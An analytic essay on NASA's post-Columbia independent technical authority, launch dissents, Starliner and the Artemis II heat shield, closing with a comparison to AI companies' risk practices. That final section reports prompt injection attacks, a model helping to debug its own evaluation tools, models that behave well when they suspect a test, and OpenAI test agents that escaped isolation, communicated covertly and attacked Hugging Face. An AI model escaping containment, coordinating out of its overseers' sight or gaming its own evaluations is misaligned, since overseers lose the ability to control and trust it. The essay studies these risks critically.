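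R7.5-1 did not explicitly give the authority power to order pictures of a shuttle in orbit. The board handled this more simply, in a separate recommendation that the US imaging agency photograph every flight in orbit as a standard requirement, so no engineer would have to show a "mandatory need".

The next two recommendations concerned existing offices. R7.5-2 would give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over everyone who worked on shuttle safety. The Rogers Commission had asked for largely the same authority in 1986, and GAO had recommended independent funding in 1990. R7.5-3 would reorganise the shuttle's Integration Office, which was supposed to make the parts of the vehicle work together but was not in charge of the orbiter. The orbiter's managers usually sent no one to the office's board meetings.

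### Owning a rule and overseeing it

The Columbia board wanted a technical authority as well as the stronger safety office that the Rogers Commission had asked for, because overseeing safety and owning the requirements give people different kinds of power. An overseer reviews a decision that the programme has already prepared and has to find a reason to object, so the programme can go ahead if the overseer is unsure. When another body owns a requirement, the programme needs that body's permission to depart from it, and has to keep to the requirement if the body is unsure.

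This puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to fly. With a technical authority and a written temperature limit for the seals, Thiokol and Marshall would have had to persuade the authority that Challenger's joints would work in the cold. Without a written limit, they would not have needed a waiver. NASA had no temperature limit for the joints in 1986, so the authority's power to write standards and look for new hazards would also have mattered.

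NASA's old argument against central funding applies here too. If a separate body decides what is safe, the programme's managers may stop thinking about safety and treat the body's approval as the end of their responsibility. The board did not want to relieve managers of that responsibility, and argued that the authority should have a voice equal to theirs. But if the two disagree, someone above them still has to decide. The board described the qualities NASA's organisation should have, but deliberately did not design it in detail.

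In 2002, the year before the accident, another group suggested a simpler check. A 14-person task force, supported by the RAND Corporation, studied how NASA might contract out more of the shuttle's operations. It found that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that such a function hold one of "three keys" to the certificate of flight readiness. NASA and the contractor that operated the shuttle would hold the other two, and any of the three could stop a launch.

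The board called the third key useful but not "a perfect solution". It said an independent safety function should be able to halt flight preparations and to step in after launch if an anomaly occurred. Authority over the launch alone would not have let anyone step in after the foam hit Columbia.

The headquarters safety office already signed the flight readiness certificate, so in a sense it could withhold approval for a launch. Before STS-113, O'Connor questioned the argument for flying with the foam problem, but the shuttle flew anyway. Requiring a signature can stop a launch only if the signer has the independence to refuse and enough analysis to justify refusing.

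### The Navy and the Aerospace Corporation

The board compared NASA with two Navy programmes, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, and with the Aerospace Corporation, a non-military, government-funded research centre that checks rockets for the Air Force. NASA had started its own comparison with the Navy before the accident. Naval Reactors, a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the nuclear reactors on American warships. SUBSAFE, which protects submarines against flooding, began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963.

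The two Navy programmes were the board's main models for independent technical authority. SUBSAFE managers could not adjust a requirement without approval from both the organisation that owned it and the one that verified compliance. Naval Reactors recorded the reasons for every technical requirement, and its director served for at least eight years. Naval Reactors also insisted on hearing minority opinions, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, management had to examine it critically itself. Since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

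The nuclear Navy had run reactors for a total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. This impressive record does not directly measure how much safer NASA could become. Years of operation are a poor basis for comparison because a shuttle's risk is concentrated in launch and re-entry, as the Columbia board noted. Miles traveled are also a poor basis, because the board credited nuclear-powered ships with 127 million miles and the shuttles with 420 million, which would make the shuttle look more experienced.

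The Navy programmes also differed from NASA in many ways, including their long-serving leaders, extensive training and, in SUBSAFE's case, relative protection from budget pressure. The board therefore could not tell how much of their success came from separating the technical authority from the programme managers. It had also chosen organisations with good records, without checking whether others with a similar structure had failed. The comparison shows that such a structure can work alongside a demanding operating schedule, but not that it would make the shuttle safe.

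The Aerospace Corporation's staff reviewed rockets from the design requirements to the launch, did their own analysis and testing, and then gave the Air Force a formal letter verifying that each vehicle was ready. The Columbia board, using figures from the corporation, said this work had significantly reduced engineering errors and resulted in a failure rate of 2.9 percent for single-use rockets, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector.

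These figures are weak evidence that independent checks caused the difference. They come from a briefing at a 2002 forum that the board's notes link to the Aerospace Corporation itself. The board did not give the number of launches behind them or say whether the two groups flew similar rockets. If commercial companies flew more new designs, for example, they would probably have had more failures even with the same checks. The Air Force may also have spent more on each launch in other ways.

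Raw loss rates are a poor measure of a safety system. By early 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8 percent, lower than the Air Force's 2.9 percent. Nobody on the board concluded from this that NASA had the better safety system. The shuttle was a different machine, and NASA took much greater care with it because it carried people.

The Aerospace Corporation had its own laboratories and analysts, which NASA's safety staff lacked, and the board considered it free of schedule and cost pressure. But its main product was a verification letter, so its example supports independent checks of launch readiness more than it supports taking control of requirements and waivers away from the programme. The board relied on the Navy's example to support the second proposal.

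### A plan before the next flight

The board let NASA fly the shuttle again before setting up the technical authority. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Recommendations* marks the recommendations NASA had to carry out before the next flight, which include the one on pictures in orbit but not R7.5-1, R7.5-2 or R7.5-3. For those three, NASA only had to prepare a detailed plan before that flight and then report annually to Congress on its progress.

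The board's reason was that such changes would take more time than NASA could reasonably spend before returning to flight. This was realistic, but it was risky because the board also expected NASA's vigilance to fade as memories of the accident did. The board predicted some resistance inside the agency and left enforcement to the White House and Congress. At a hearing nine days after the report was published, Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Committee on Science, said he was concerned that NASA was already promoting changes to its safety organisation that did not appear to address any of the problems the board had found.

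## Did independent technical authority work at NASA?

NASA set up an independent technical authority before the shuttle flew again after Columbia, but redesigned it about a year later. By 2006 the officials who held the authority could formally record an objection to a launch and make sure the head of the agency heard it, but they could not stop him from launching. NASA lost no more shuttles, though it flew too few missions after the reform to show whether the reform was the reason.

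### From warrant holders to three chains of command

In late 2004 NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, who had been deputy director of Marshall. According to Government Executive's *Risky Business*, he was the first NASA executive to "own" the technical requirements and the only one who could waive them. The shuttle could not fly without his signature on the readiness certificate. Earlier chief engineers had mostly given advice.

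Geveden delegated much of this work to experts called warrant holders, 44 of them by spring 2005. Some were responsible for a whole system, such as the orbiter, and others for a discipline, such as thermal analysis. Each warrant belonged to a named person, who could approve or refuse a departure from a requirement without asking Geveden. Their funding came from a headquarters pool instead of the shuttle programme's budget. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had as much authority as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disagreements between them.

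NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists could investigate urgent technical problems in any programme. This addressed the Columbia board's criticism that safety staff could not do their own detailed analysis.

Michael Griffin, who became NASA's Administrator in April 2005, replaced the warrants after the first shuttle flight that followed Columbia and moved the authority into the ordinary engineering departments at NASA's centres. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the resulting system as it stood in about 2008, with three technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Each passed from the Administrator to a chief at headquarters, then through the centres to individuals such as a project's chief engineer.

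| | Warrant system, 2004–05 | System after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the authority | Named experts with a personal warrant | Officials in the engineering, safety and health chains |
| Who was responsible for a technical requirement | The chief engineer and the warrant holders | Whichever office had set it |
| Who paid | A headquarters pool | Sources separate from the programme or project |
| Who settled disputes | Headquarters | The next level up in both chains, and finally the Administrator |

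The new system put the authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but it also made it less clear who owned the rules. The FAQs avoid the word "owned" because "no one really owns a requirement". Programmes could set detailed requirements of their own and later drop them. For example, if NASA required a certain safety margin for a tank and a project added extra, the project could remove the extra by itself and needed the technical authority's approval only to go below NASA's minimum. Projects still paid most of their engineers, so those engineers could not hold technical authority.

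### How a dissent reaches the Administrator

The formal process, according to the FAQs, works like this:

1. A review board discusses a decision, and its chair may ask the members for their views. Each can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a "Dissenting Opinion".
2. To raise one, a member must believe that the decision should change for the good of NASA and that it is important enough for higher management to review. The member must also ask specifically for the dissent to go on the record and through the process.
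3. The project manager and the project's chief engineer try to resolve the disagreement.
4. If they fail, they take it together to the next level of management and of technical authority, and so on upwards.
5. If nobody can settle it lower down, the Administrator decides.

Under NASA's newer rules, managers must send a formal dissent to a higher level if it remains unresolved. Allan McDonald had no right to that kind of escalation on the night before Challenger's launch.

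But a dissent does not automatically stop the work. A manager can go ahead "at risk" during the appeal if the next level up knows beforehand, although the FAQs say that people should settle the matter first whenever possible. When a programme wants to depart from one of the technical authority's own requirements, the authority's decision is binding, and the programme has to comply or appeal. On other questions the technical authority is one member of a board, and has to appeal if the chair decides against it.

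### The Task Group's verdict

In July 2003 NASA's Administrator appointed an independent panel to check whether the agency had carried out the 15 recommendations required before the next flight. The panel, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), found that NASA had met 12 of them. For one of these, NASA now had the agreement on photographing shuttles in orbit, and some of its staff had the security clearances to use it. The three it had not met all concerned debris. NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding debris, made the orbiter tough enough to withstand it, or developed a repair that a crew could rely on.

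The Task Group found that NASA's plan for the technical authority matched what the Columbia board had intended, but that people inside the agency were still resisting it. NASA openly rejected the board's separate proposal that safety offices at the centres report directly to headquarters, and the Task Group sympathised with that decision. The Task Group did not assess NASA's culture, partly because the board had made no specific recommendation for changing it.

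Seven task group members thought this verdict left too good an impression. In an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, written before the next flight, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) described what they had seen over two years. They wrote that NASA had encouraged everyone to speak up and "more people were talking, but not many more were listening." Rank and strong personalities often still mattered more than facts.

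Their most worrying example concerned the tank. The shuttle programme told the tank's engineers to keep debris impacts below 1,500 foot-pounds, a limit that came from unvalidated models. After the engineers had modified the tanks to meet it, tests showed that the carbon panels on the wing could not reliably survive such an impact. Managers responded by switching their analysis from worst-case assumptions to best estimates. When the Task Group asked whether the tank would change once the final results came in, it was told no, because "we're changing the models so we don't have to change the tank".

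The annex also casts doubt on one apparent success of the warrant system, the drop in waivers. Government Executive reported that Geveden and his experts had about 300 waiver requests to review before the next flight, compared with 6,000 waivers for Columbia. But the tank project had put its shortfalls in a "Verification Limitations Document" and claimed that this made waivers unnecessary. The smaller number therefore doesn't prove that the shuttle met more of its requirements. The technical authority's main power was to refuse waivers, so managers could get around it by not requesting them.

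The shuttle programme also ignored a formal request from the new engineering centre. Ralph Roe, who had headed the shuttle's vehicle engineering office during Columbia's last flight and now worked at the centre, asked the programme to pause so that experts could evaluate the debris models. The centre did later carry out a limited review.

The seven members did see NASA deal with one serious danger, ice on one of the tank's fuel lines. Managers had not treated the ice as debris that could destroy the orbiter until Griffin made them. He also delayed the launch until July 2005 to add a heater. Crippen and colleagues credited his personal intervention, not the technical authority.

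These critics chose their examples to make a case, and the other members of the Task Group did not sign the annex. But the examples are specific, and the next flight supported the critics' concern about the foam.

### Foam falls again

Discovery launched on flight STS-114 on 26 July 2005. A piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off a ramp that shielded pipes and cables on the side of the tank. It missed the orbiter, and the crew landed safely. The foam that destroyed Columbia had weighed 1.67 pounds. Engineers had expected the largest pieces to weigh about a tenth of a pound, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. NASA's spokesman told Kestenbaum (2005), "We were wrong." The agency did not fly another shuttle for almost a year.

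The flight needed the chief engineer's approval, so the independent authority failed to prevent the loss of foam. This is not strong evidence against independence, because an engineer free from schedule pressure can still be wrong about how foam breaks, which nobody at NASA understood well. The flight does show that control over requirements was not enough without better knowledge of the foam.

### Two votes against launching STS-121

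NASA removed the ramps that had shed the foam. Engineers then worried most about the "ice-frost ramps", pieces of foam over 37 metal fittings on the tank. They had found cracks under the thick foam there. The heaviest piece known to have come off one weighed about 0.09 pounds, but according to models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds were possible. In the worst case, a piece that size could destroy an orbiter.

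Engineers tested a new design in a wind tunnel, but a large chunk of it blew off, while the old design lost only a little foam, Spaceflight Now reported. Managers decided to fly with the old one. At headquarters, Bryan O'Connor, still NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the new chief engineer, opposed the decision.

NASA rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from these ramps would probably destroy a shuttle at some point if NASA flew about 100 more missions with them, though it planned only about 17. Discovery's next flight, STS-121, would be the first in the shuttle's history with a risk that NASA officially classed as unacceptable, as Harwood reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006).

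The Flight Readiness Review lasted two days and ended on 17 June 2006. Wayne Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia and was now the programme manager, estimated that 250 people were in the room, and others watched from overflow rooms. At the end, Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the board. O'Connor and Scolese voted "no-go", and Hale said that everyone else voted to fly.

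NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) described broader opposition, including at the Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centres. Marshall's engineers had predicted that foam would break off the ice-frost ramps four times on this flight. Gerstenmaier was counting only members of the board, which may explain the difference. He also said the engineers disagreed with each other, so it would be wrong to describe the dispute as engineers against managers.

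O'Connor thought a large piece of foam might do damage the crew could not repair, and NASA would then lose the orbiter. But the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue, so he considered the risk unacceptable for the vehicle but acceptable for the crew. He voted no partly to make sure the decision went to Griffin. Scolese believed NASA should fix the ramps first. Both men signed the certificate, adding by hand that they were no-go but did not object to the flight. O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said in their joint *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

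Griffin explained his decision to reporters that afternoon. According to NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), he gave these reasons:

- He did not believe that the danger was "probable", because the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had never caused the loss of a vehicle.
- Falling foam would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit. The crew could then inspect it, try a repair, or wait on the station. Hale said that the station could support them for about 82 days, and that Atlantis could launch 41 to 47 days after a call for help.
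- NASA had to retire the shuttle by 2010. Waiting now could mean rushing through as many as six flights in the last year.
- A hurried new design might be worse than the old one, and flying would help engineers understand the problem.

He admitted that he was risking the programme, but he did not think he was risking the crew. He said he would move to shut the programme down if NASA lost another shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

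### Was the system working or failing?

Griffin thought independent technical authority had worked. In *The Role of Governance*, an article for NASA's staff magazine, he wrote that the programme had decided to launch, that the engineering and safety officials had appealed, and that the dispute had come to him because nobody could settle it at a lower level. But O'Connor told reporters that he did not plan to appeal, because Griffin had attended the review and had already accepted the risk there.

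Either way, this was a great improvement on the decision to launch Challenger. In 1986 the officials who could have stopped the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. In 2006 the head of NASA heard the dissenters' objections in person, and he had to defend his decision in public. The two main dissenters said they had received a fair hearing, and both kept their jobs.

But this was not the independent authority that the Columbia board had proposed, because the person who accepted the risk in 2006 was also responsible for the schedule and cited the schedule as one of his reasons. Fourteen months earlier, Government Executive had described the chief engineer's signature as the power to stop a launch, but in 2006 the chief engineer signed the launch certificate and wrote on it that he opposed the launch.

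Griffin said that "advisors advise" and the Administrator decides. He argued that NASA would not need an Administrator if it flew only when everyone agreed. He was right that someone has to weigh safety against other goals, and that technical officials can be too cautious. But his view reduces the technical authority to an adviser just when it disagrees most strongly with the programme.

Griffin's argument from the flight record was weak. If the ramps had a 1 percent chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, the chance of at least one such loss over 100 flights would be 63 percent, which fits the label "probable". But the chance of flying 114 times without such a loss would still be 32 percent, so the clean record was consistent with the engineers' rating. His argument about the few flights before a redesign was stronger, because the same 1 percent chance adds up to only about 3 percent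 over three flights.

Griffin's best argument was the plan to rescue the crew. Unlike Columbia's crew, Discovery's would have their shuttle inspected for damage and could wait on the space station for rescue. But Griffin went too far in saying that he was not risking the crew. Atlantis, the rescue shuttle, would have flown with the same ramps, and O'Connor admitted that there would be no time to change them. A rescue could also have failed for other reasons.

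The process therefore worked as Griffin had redesigned it to. It got the disagreement to the top of NASA and made the reasons public, but it left the final judgement with someone who also wanted to keep to the schedule.

### The 2018 review

In 2017 NASA began an internal review of whether its technical authority still did what the Columbia board had intended. The review team first proposed narrowing the scope of the formal authority, but changed its recommendation after comments from across the agency. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that senior managers decided in April 2018 to keep both the structure and the independent funding.

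They also told the chief financial officer to define the minimum number of technical authorities who needed independent funding, and to identify any gaps. This suggests that the agency did not fully know how it was funding the independence it had promised 15 years earlier. Ralph Roe, by now NASA's chief engineer, was to lead the implementation of the decisions.

The team had also suggested guidelines for when an ordinary disagreement should become a formal dissent. The managers decided instead to explain the existing dissent process better, speed it up where appropriate, and teach staff that they had a responsibility to use it. This was sensible, because a right to appeal is of little use to engineers who do not know how it works, but it would help only if managers welcomed the appeals.

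### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on its first test flight with a crew. Five thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a time it could not move forward. It docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should come home in it. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

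Officials said at the time that the decision was unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, admitted to some tension but told reporters that it was not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting", according to The Space Review.

*We failed them*, in The Space Review, summarises investigators' later interviews with 66 people, who gave a different account. One said "there was yelling in meetings", and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some thought NASA and Boeing managers were lobbying for the Starliner capsule instead of analysing the data objectively, and the investigators concluded that this discouraged dissent. Some also felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof before Challenger's launch and during Columbia's flight.

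This is a reason to be careful with managers' praise for their own meetings, including the 2006 review. The praise for that review is more believable because Scolese, who lost the argument, shared it. He told the Los Angeles Times, "Everybody was free to express their views."

The investigators also found signs of the old drift in standards. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might get hotter than they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving these problems. One root cause was NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the programme, which left it without enough data about the capsule. Without such data, an independent engineer who owns a requirement may be unable to judge whether a contractor's hardware meets it. The other root causes were weak systems engineering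 at Boeing and NASA's wish to have two companies that could carry its astronauts, which led it to accept more risk.

Delays also kept Starliner within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. Crippen and colleagues had criticised the same pattern in 2005, when a launch always seemed to be a few months away and engineers chose quick solutions over better ones.

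NASA was also slow to classify the flight correctly, declaring it a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, in February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said an earlier declaration would have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding how the crew came home. Jared Isaacman, the Administrator, said in NASA's announcement that the aim of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. In September 2026, Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* reported that no astronauts would fly on Starliner until 2028 because it needed more safety changes.

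Even so, the doubters got the result they wanted in 2024, and they had good reason to worry. Another thruster failed while the empty capsule was returning, leaving only one to control movement in one direction. If that one had failed with astronauts aboard, the investigators wrote, the crew would have died. It is harder to say how much the formal dissent process contributed to the decision, because NASA had another way to bring the crew home, which made caution much easier to choose.

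### The Artemis II heat shield

Artemis II, NASA's first mission to send astronauts around the Moon since Apollo, raised a similar question without such an alternative. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield lost charred material in a way engineers had not predicted. In December 2024 NASA said that gas trapped inside the shield had caused the loss. It decided to keep the shield already fitted for Artemis II and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on STS-114, publicly objected.

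As with STS-121, NASA planned to fly with a known flaw and improve the design later. But Griffin had relied on the space station as a refuge, and a capsule returning from the Moon has to re-enter with the heat shield it has. The case for flying therefore depended much more on whether NASA's engineers understood the damage. A safe landing could not show that they did, as Feynman had argued about the O-rings.

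### What can the reform take credit for?

In its last progress report on the Columbia recommendations, NASA wrote that STS-114 and STS-121, the first two flights after the accident, had "dramatically demonstrated" the results of its work. But even at the loss rate before the reforms, two shuttles in 113 flights, the chance of two safe flights in a row was more than 96 percent.

The whole record after Columbia, 22 more shuttle flights without a loss, is not much more informative. The chance of that result would have been about 67 percent if the reforms had done nothing and about 82 percent if they had halved the risk, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart. NASA also changed the tank, inspected every orbiter in space and prepared for rescues, so even a much longer safe record would not show which of these changes had helped.

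The reform is better judged by what people did when they disagreed, and on that measure it deserves some credit. NASA could no longer fly a shuttle without looking for damage, and in 2006 its two top technical officials could openly oppose a launch without losing their positions. But the technical authority did not clearly stop a flight on its own in any of these disputes. Griffin ordered the heater in 2005 and overruled the no-go votes in 2006, so safety in both cases depended heavily on one Administrator's judgement.

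## Are AI companies normalizing risk in the same way?

Since 2025, several writers have argued that AI companies are getting used to known faults, as NASA did, because nothing terrible has happened yet. Some of their examples fit parts of the pattern well, but none clearly fits all of it. This is partly because AI companies have rarely had a written standard as plain as NASA's rule against debris, and partly because outsiders know much less about these companies' decisions than about NASA's.

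### Who makes the comparison

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea in 2025 to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or e-mail so that an AI model reading it follows them. Rehberger argues that companies let models take consequential actions even though nobody can make the models follow their instructions reliably. Because nothing usually goes wrong, he argues, companies relax or drop human checks, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's essay at length and endorses it.

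Willison worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused an economic loss large enough to make headlines. The absence of such a loss doesn't tell us whether he is right about the danger, because there would also be none if the danger were small.

The April 2026 essay *Moonshot Safety: What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* makes more specific accusations against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It objects that one Claude model helped repair the tools for its own evaluation, that Anthropic had not defined its next level of safeguards as promised, and that outside testers typically get only days with a new model. It contrasts Anthropic's conduct with NASA's decision to halt the Apollo programme for 20 months after the 1967 fire.

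The longest treatment is by Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare Challenger with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find the same four mechanisms in each: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. They think all four are at work in AI companies, but concede that "consistency is not proof".

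That concession matters because their evidence about the companies is thin. For example, they write that the burden of proof has shifted exactly as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this claim were published between 2014 and 2018, too early to show how anyone makes decisions about today's models. They also picked three organisations that had disasters, so their cases cannot show how often the same pressures end harmlessly.

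Some critics think the companies are taking these risks knowingly. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people backed a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking in November 2026, the day before the company went public. Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement. A company that warns of a catastrophe and carries on fits Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette better than Vaughan's account, in which people stop seeing the danger.

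### Four conditions

AI companies clearly take risks, but calling this normalization of deviance requires showing that a company had a standard, departed from it, accepted the departure because no harm had followed, and made the new level its baseline for later decisions. NASA's handling of the O-rings meets all four conditions. Because shuttles had flown safely with burned rings, NASA replaced its standard of no erosion with a limit of 0.090 inches.

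| Case | Earlier standard? | Departure? | Accepted because no harm followed? | New baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies tolerating prompt injection | Only a general security principle | Yes | Plausibly | Plausibly |
| Claude Opus 4.6 debugging its own evaluation tools | None published | Only from practice in other fields | Partly | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reaching its benchmark limits | Yes | Yes | No, staff judged the model itself | Partly |
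| Models that suspect a test | Apparently no limit | Nothing to measure against | Unclear | Possibly |
| OpenAI's agents breaking their isolation | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |

Rehberger's case is strongest on the last two conditions and weakest on the first, because its standard is the old principle that software should not trust input from strangers, rather than a promise by a particular company. The passages Willison quotes also describe companies in general, so there is no single decision to look up.

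### A model that helped to test itself

The self-testing case comes from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. Under time pressure, staff used the model extensively to debug Anthropic's evaluation tools and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

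Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small this time. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason may be partly circular if Opus 4.6 had worked on the tools used to look for that evidence.

*Moonshot Safety* quotes Anthropic as "actively monitoring" the problem but leaves out the end of the sentence, where the company says it is developing mitigations. The essay also states that nobody independently checked the affected tools. Anthropic's passage neither mentions such a check nor rules one out.

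The bigger difficulty is that the essay itself reports finding no rule on this subject at any AI company or in any regulation. The lack of a rule is a good argument for writing one, but it also means Anthropic had no standard of its own to drift away from. Financial auditors must be independent of the companies they audit, and the essay reasonably proposes a similar requirement, under which no model at or above the capability level under test could work on the evaluation without a documented reason and an independent review.

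Anthropic later used Opus 4.6 as a grader in tests of its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the entry *Claude Opus 4.6* in an online guide to Mythos Preview's system card. The proposed rule would allow this because Opus 4.6 was the weaker model, but the arrangement still depends on Anthropic having assessed Opus 4.6 correctly.

### Limits that stopped giving clear answers

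The same system card contains a better match. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses numbered AI Safety Levels to set the safeguards a model needs as its abilities grow. The company had set benchmark scores for AI research ability, and if a model scored below them, it could easily conclude that the model did not need level 4 safeguards. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores.

Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. The actual threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could do this with current or near-future supporting software, though some thought it could with powerful enough software. Anthropic released the model under level 3.

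So the model reached an existing standard, but the scores were only a shortcut, and passing them meant Anthropic had to look more closely. In a review also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a narrow pass can be valid but replies that "thresholds exist for a reason".

The third condition is not met, because Anthropic argued from what the model could do and not from a record of harmless releases. It also took the extra precaution of preparing a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. With the previous model, it had promised to write such a report for every more capable model, to the standard that applies above the threshold, so that compliance would not depend on subjective judgements like this one. However, it published the report after the release, so outsiders could not examine the argument beforehand.

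Anthropic's handling of the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons looks more like drift. Anthropic wrote that its case for ruling out this danger was "less clear" than it would like, and that the same had been true of the previous model. It still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Part of the evidence was a trial in which the model gave people slightly less help than its predecessor had, which is reassuring only if the predecessor was safely below the threshold. If a test is meant to rule out a danger, serious doubt should count against release, just as Thiokol's engineers first treated doubt about the cold as a reason to wait. But Anthropic had no result showing that the model had crossed the threshold, so its doubt is weaker evidence of danger than a burned O-ring.

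*Moonshot Safety* also accuses Anthropic of breaking a 2023 promise to define level 4 before training any level 3 model, and says level 4 was still undefined in April 2026. "Undefined" is too strong, because the February system card refers to two capability thresholds at level 4 and gives the safeguards required for the one on AI research. Anthropic may still have been late, or have left other parts of level 4 unfinished.

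A later system card, for Claude Opus 4.8, comes close to the fourth condition. Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and that catastrophic risk remained low with current safeguards. Comparing a new model with an older one is sensible if the first assessment was sound. But Mulloy judged O-ring damage in the same way, by whether it was "within our experience base", and that test could not correct a mistake in the experience base itself.

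### Models that suspect a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it classifies the situation as a test. Anthropic investigated this "evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.5 before releasing the model.

Anthropic has apparently set no maximum for how suspicious a model can be, so it is unclear whether a suspicious model departs from a standard. Without a maximum, people may compare each model only with the last, and the level they regard as normal could rise with each release without anyone breaking a rule.

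### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents should have had no internet access and no contact with each other. The attack was the fourth in a series of warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission.
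- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the people on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the evaluations.
- On 11 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI needed about another week to work out what was happening, as Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out.

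This case meets the first two conditions more clearly than any other. The July restart also resembles NASA's response to the foam on STS-7, when the agency repaired the damage without dealing with the cause.

The third condition is harder to establish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. People cannot get used to a danger they have not heard about, so the leaders' case is better described as structural secrecy. The staff on call in June did know about the board. They may have seen similar behaviour before and come to regard it as harmless, but there is no public evidence of what they were thinking. The episode also lasted less than seven weeks, and OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards, so the agents' behaviour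 did not become an accepted baseline.

OpenAI did invite three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to investigate. Jackson and Ford report that the researchers had six days, and that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the first warning. There were so many records that the researchers relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident. The Rogers Commission could question Thiokol's managers under oath about a single half-hour conversation. That kind of evidence is needed to show why people accepted a warning, and nobody has yet been able to get it from an AI company.

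### Evidence that the companies are correcting themselves

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began restricting internet access and isolating its test environments more strictly, and put significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. If companies were simply getting used to bad behaviour, we would expect them to leave it alone.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the means of shutting the model down had failed.

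The changes that OpenAI made soon after the attack, including the August pause, are weak evidence about drift, since NASA also stopped flying after it lost a shuttle. Better evidence comes from how an organisation handles warnings that have not yet hurt anyone. The September pause is more informative because the escape was much smaller than the one in July, though it also suggests that the August repairs were incomplete. OpenAI had also responded well earlier in the summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for very long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and built new tests. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. NASA was similarly uneven, reducing most threats aggressively while it tolerated foam.

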